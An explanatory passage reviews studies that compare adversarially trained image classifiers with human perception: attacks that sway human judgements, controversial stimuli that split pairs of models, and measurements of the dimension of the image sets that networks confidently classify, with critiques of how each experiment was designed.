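Attacks affect people much more when they are made with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three trained against L2 attacks, at limits of 1, 3 and 10. They used PGD to alter photographs from nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then picked one of the nine categories.

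The largest changes in the main comparison had an L2 norm of 30, ten times the usual ImageNet limit. A change of this size, spread evenly over the picture, moves every colour value by about 20/255. Random noise of this size doesn't stop people recognising objects. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm.

Attacks on the network trained at a limit of 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the attacks targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category didn't work either, so attacking the robust network was an unusually efficient way to change what people see.

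If a tester kept the original labels after changing images by an L2 distance of 30, many of the answers marked wrong for a robust model would match people's answers.

Showing attacked images to people could also help distinguish robust models from fragile ones, since only the robust networks' images had a strong effect. It would not reliably rank the robust models, because images from the network trained at a limit of 10 changed people's answers less than those from the network trained at 3, even though the first had trained against larger attacks. A fragile defence might also pass the test, since large attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced recognisable pictures even though small ones broke it.

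### Why shared sensitivities are only partial evidence

These experiments test whether a change that affects a network also affects people. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears and by a faint texture that people ignore. If an attack draws a dog's ears on a cat, both the network and a person will classify the image as a dog. The experiment shows that they share one feature, but it would not reveal that the network also relies on the texture.

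Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a second network, trained in the same way as the first but from a different random start. Changes to an image typically had to be about twice as large for people's answers to change as often as this network's. People and the network may therefore respond to the same features but switch categories at different points.

### Images that split two models

A stricter test looks for disagreements. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed making images that two models confidently place in different classes. For models that must choose one class, the score to maximise is

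controversiality = min( p₁(A | x), p₂(B | x) )

where p₁(A | x) is the probability that the first model gives to class A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. If the first model is 95% sure of a 3 and the second is 60% sure of a 7, the score is 0.60. It can be high only when both models are confident.

If two models label an image differently, at least one must be wrong, and people's answers can show which. This method doesn't require a norm bound or the assumption that a label has stayed the same.

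On CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues tested how well seven models predicted the judgements of 60 people, who rated how likely each class was to be present in an image and could reject them all. A joint energy model, which learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, predicted these ratings best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary networks. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

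When the method generated images to compare two ordinary networks, people usually saw none of the ten classes in them. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's categories more human-like, at least for small pictures. But a model that wins such a comparison may still categorise images very differently from people, because the comparison shows only that it is closer to them than its rivals are.

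### Robust ImageNet models compared with people

Reznik and colleagues extended the test to four adversarially trained ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Optimising pixels directly can produce images in which people see no object, which says little about where people draw the line between a lion and a race car. The researchers therefore searched among the pictures that BigGAN, an image generator, can produce. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. The search adjusted these 128 numbers and two more that controlled the mixture of the two target classes. For models 1 and 2 and target classes A and B, it minimised

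loss = −log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

If both models give their target class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6. As with the earlier score, a good value requires both models to give their target class a high probability.

The search used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES:

1. The algorithm draws 22 sets of the 130 numbers at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
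2. BigGAN turns each set into a picture, and both models classify it.
3. The algorithm shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets with the lowest loss.
4. It repeats these steps up to 500 times and makes the final picture from the centre of the distribution.

Because the search never uses the models' gradients, a model can't mislead it by masking them.

Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, which give 56 ordered pairs, and the four models form six pairs. For each combination of class pair and model pair, they kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in all. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched a participant's choice.

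| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Made to split that model from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four models | Made to split two of the other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | All | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other participants | Made to split a given model from another | 85.0–86.8% |

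### Why scores near 50% were partly built in

The experiment's design guarantees part of the result in the first row, which appears to show that robust models capture nothing about human categories. Two models gave different answers for each picture, and participants had to choose one of those answers. Each choice therefore counted as a success for one model and a failure for the other. As a result, the four models' scores average about 50%, and would do so however human-like the models were.

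Four models could each agree with people on 95% of ordinary photographs and make their mistakes on different images. A search for images on which the models disagree would find those mistakes, and all four could again score about 50% on the images it found.

An individual model could have scored well above 50% under this design. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one model's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement between participants. That model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, depending on which of the four they used. The real scores thus show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others on these pictures.

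The same limitation applies to the pictures on which all ten participants agreed. The models scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on these, and close to 50% on judgements that participants called certain, so no model matched people well whenever the picture was clear. But these scores don't show that all four models failed independently, because whenever one model agreed with the participants, another disagreed.

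A second measure, which also accounts for confidence, runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't have to average zero across the models. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, both significantly above zero, so they had a weak tendency to be more confident when people agreed with them. The transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

### Models that were not used to make the images

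The 17 other models give a fairer comparison because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make or select the pictures, so the design didn't limit how often these models could agree with people. On average, they matched an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Agreement expected by chance is 50%, and the models' agreement above that level was a little over half of that between people.

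This comparison still uses unusually difficult pictures. If robust models share weaknesses because they train in similar ways, a picture that fools one of the four may also fool some of the 17. The 67.3% therefore doesn't estimate agreement on everyday photographs. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the models more or less human-like.

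Among the 17 models, those with higher accuracy on attacked images did not agree with people significantly more often. The study could have missed a moderate relationship, because with 17 models a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance. All the models were also built for the same L∞ limit of 4/255. Still, the result does not support using a RobustBench score in place of asking people.

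The four original models did much better on pictures designed to make other models disagree, which suggests that many of their mistakes were specific to each model. Reznik and colleagues connect this with *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same response inside a model as a natural one. How well people recognised one model's metamers correlated closely with how well other models recognised them. To find where a new model departs from human categories, a tester should therefore make images for that model and not just reuse an existing set.

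Reznik and colleagues suggest that training models to represent what images of each class look like might bring their categories closer to people's. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near its training images, whereas this kind of training could also guide its answers on images further away. Chang Ortega and colleagues provide some support for this, as their joint energy models best reproduced how people's answers divide on ambiguous CIFAR-10 pictures when training struck an intermediate balance between classifying images and modelling them. Their tests did not include controversial images, so they don't show whether such training would close the 14-point gap.

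### Measuring everything a network accepts

Controversial images show individual disagreements. Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call a perceptual manifold.

To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of class c, keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. They stop once the probability passes 0.9, then repeat the process from new noise images.

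They estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D independent directions. If the variances in three directions are 4, 4 and 0, PR is 8²/32 = 2. If they are 9, 1 and 0, PR is 10²/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

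PR was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for natural photographs of a class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's PR exceeded 130,000.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, PR fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Most samples still looked like noise, even those from robust networks. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest PR in robust networks. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise samples of a horse (PR 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80).

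Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. The pictures that strongly matched "a photo of a bedroom" had a PR above 135,000, and so did those that matched a string of random letters. The high dimension therefore has little to do with how varied real bedrooms are.

### Is the comparison with photographs fair?

Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole image space for networks but used existing photographs for people, who would also confidently recognise cats in cartoons, silhouettes and noisy pictures. If we measured the network using only the photographs that it confidently labels "cat", its dimension would probably be close to 10 or 20 too, because these would be mostly the same photographs that people label "cat".

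How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose photographs of cats vary in 10 directions, with a variance of 20 in each, and that people also accept any of these photographs with random noise added to every colour value. The set that people accept then extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, PR rises only from 10 to about 13. With much heavier noise, at a standard deviation of 0.3, it reaches about 56. Tolerance for noise alone would therefore leave people's PR far below 3,060, though nobody has measured the rest of what they accept.

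The sampling method causes another problem. It starts from random noise, which already varies in every dimension. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to classify the noise confidently as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise, the sample size Salvatore and colleagues used, should give a PR of about 3,063, practically the same as the ordinary network's. A robust network needs larger changes, which can push the samples towards common patterns and lower PR. Part of the trend across the 18 networks may therefore simply be that robust networks are harder to fool.

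An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. The researchers searched for confidently classified images within random flat slices of the 3,072-dimensional image space. If slices with only 20 dimensions usually contain such an image, the set of these images must have about 3,072 − 20 = 3,052 dimensions. By this measure, models with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate and coped better with random noise and common corruptions. The study didn't measure accuracy under attack, so the two results are compatible, but a tester can't treat low dimension as a general sign of a good model.

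The comparison establishes that networks classify images as cats with high confidence even when the images look like noise to people, and that most robust networks still do this. The exact ratio between 3,060 and 10 is much less informative. A fairer study would show people samples from each network's set, along with cartoons and other unusual pictures, and ask them to name what they see.

Dimension would also be hard to use for checking new defences. Salvatore and colleagues left out models that mask their gradients, because sampling them would have taken much more computation. If the search stopped early on such a model, the result would reflect the search's failure rather than which images the model accepts.
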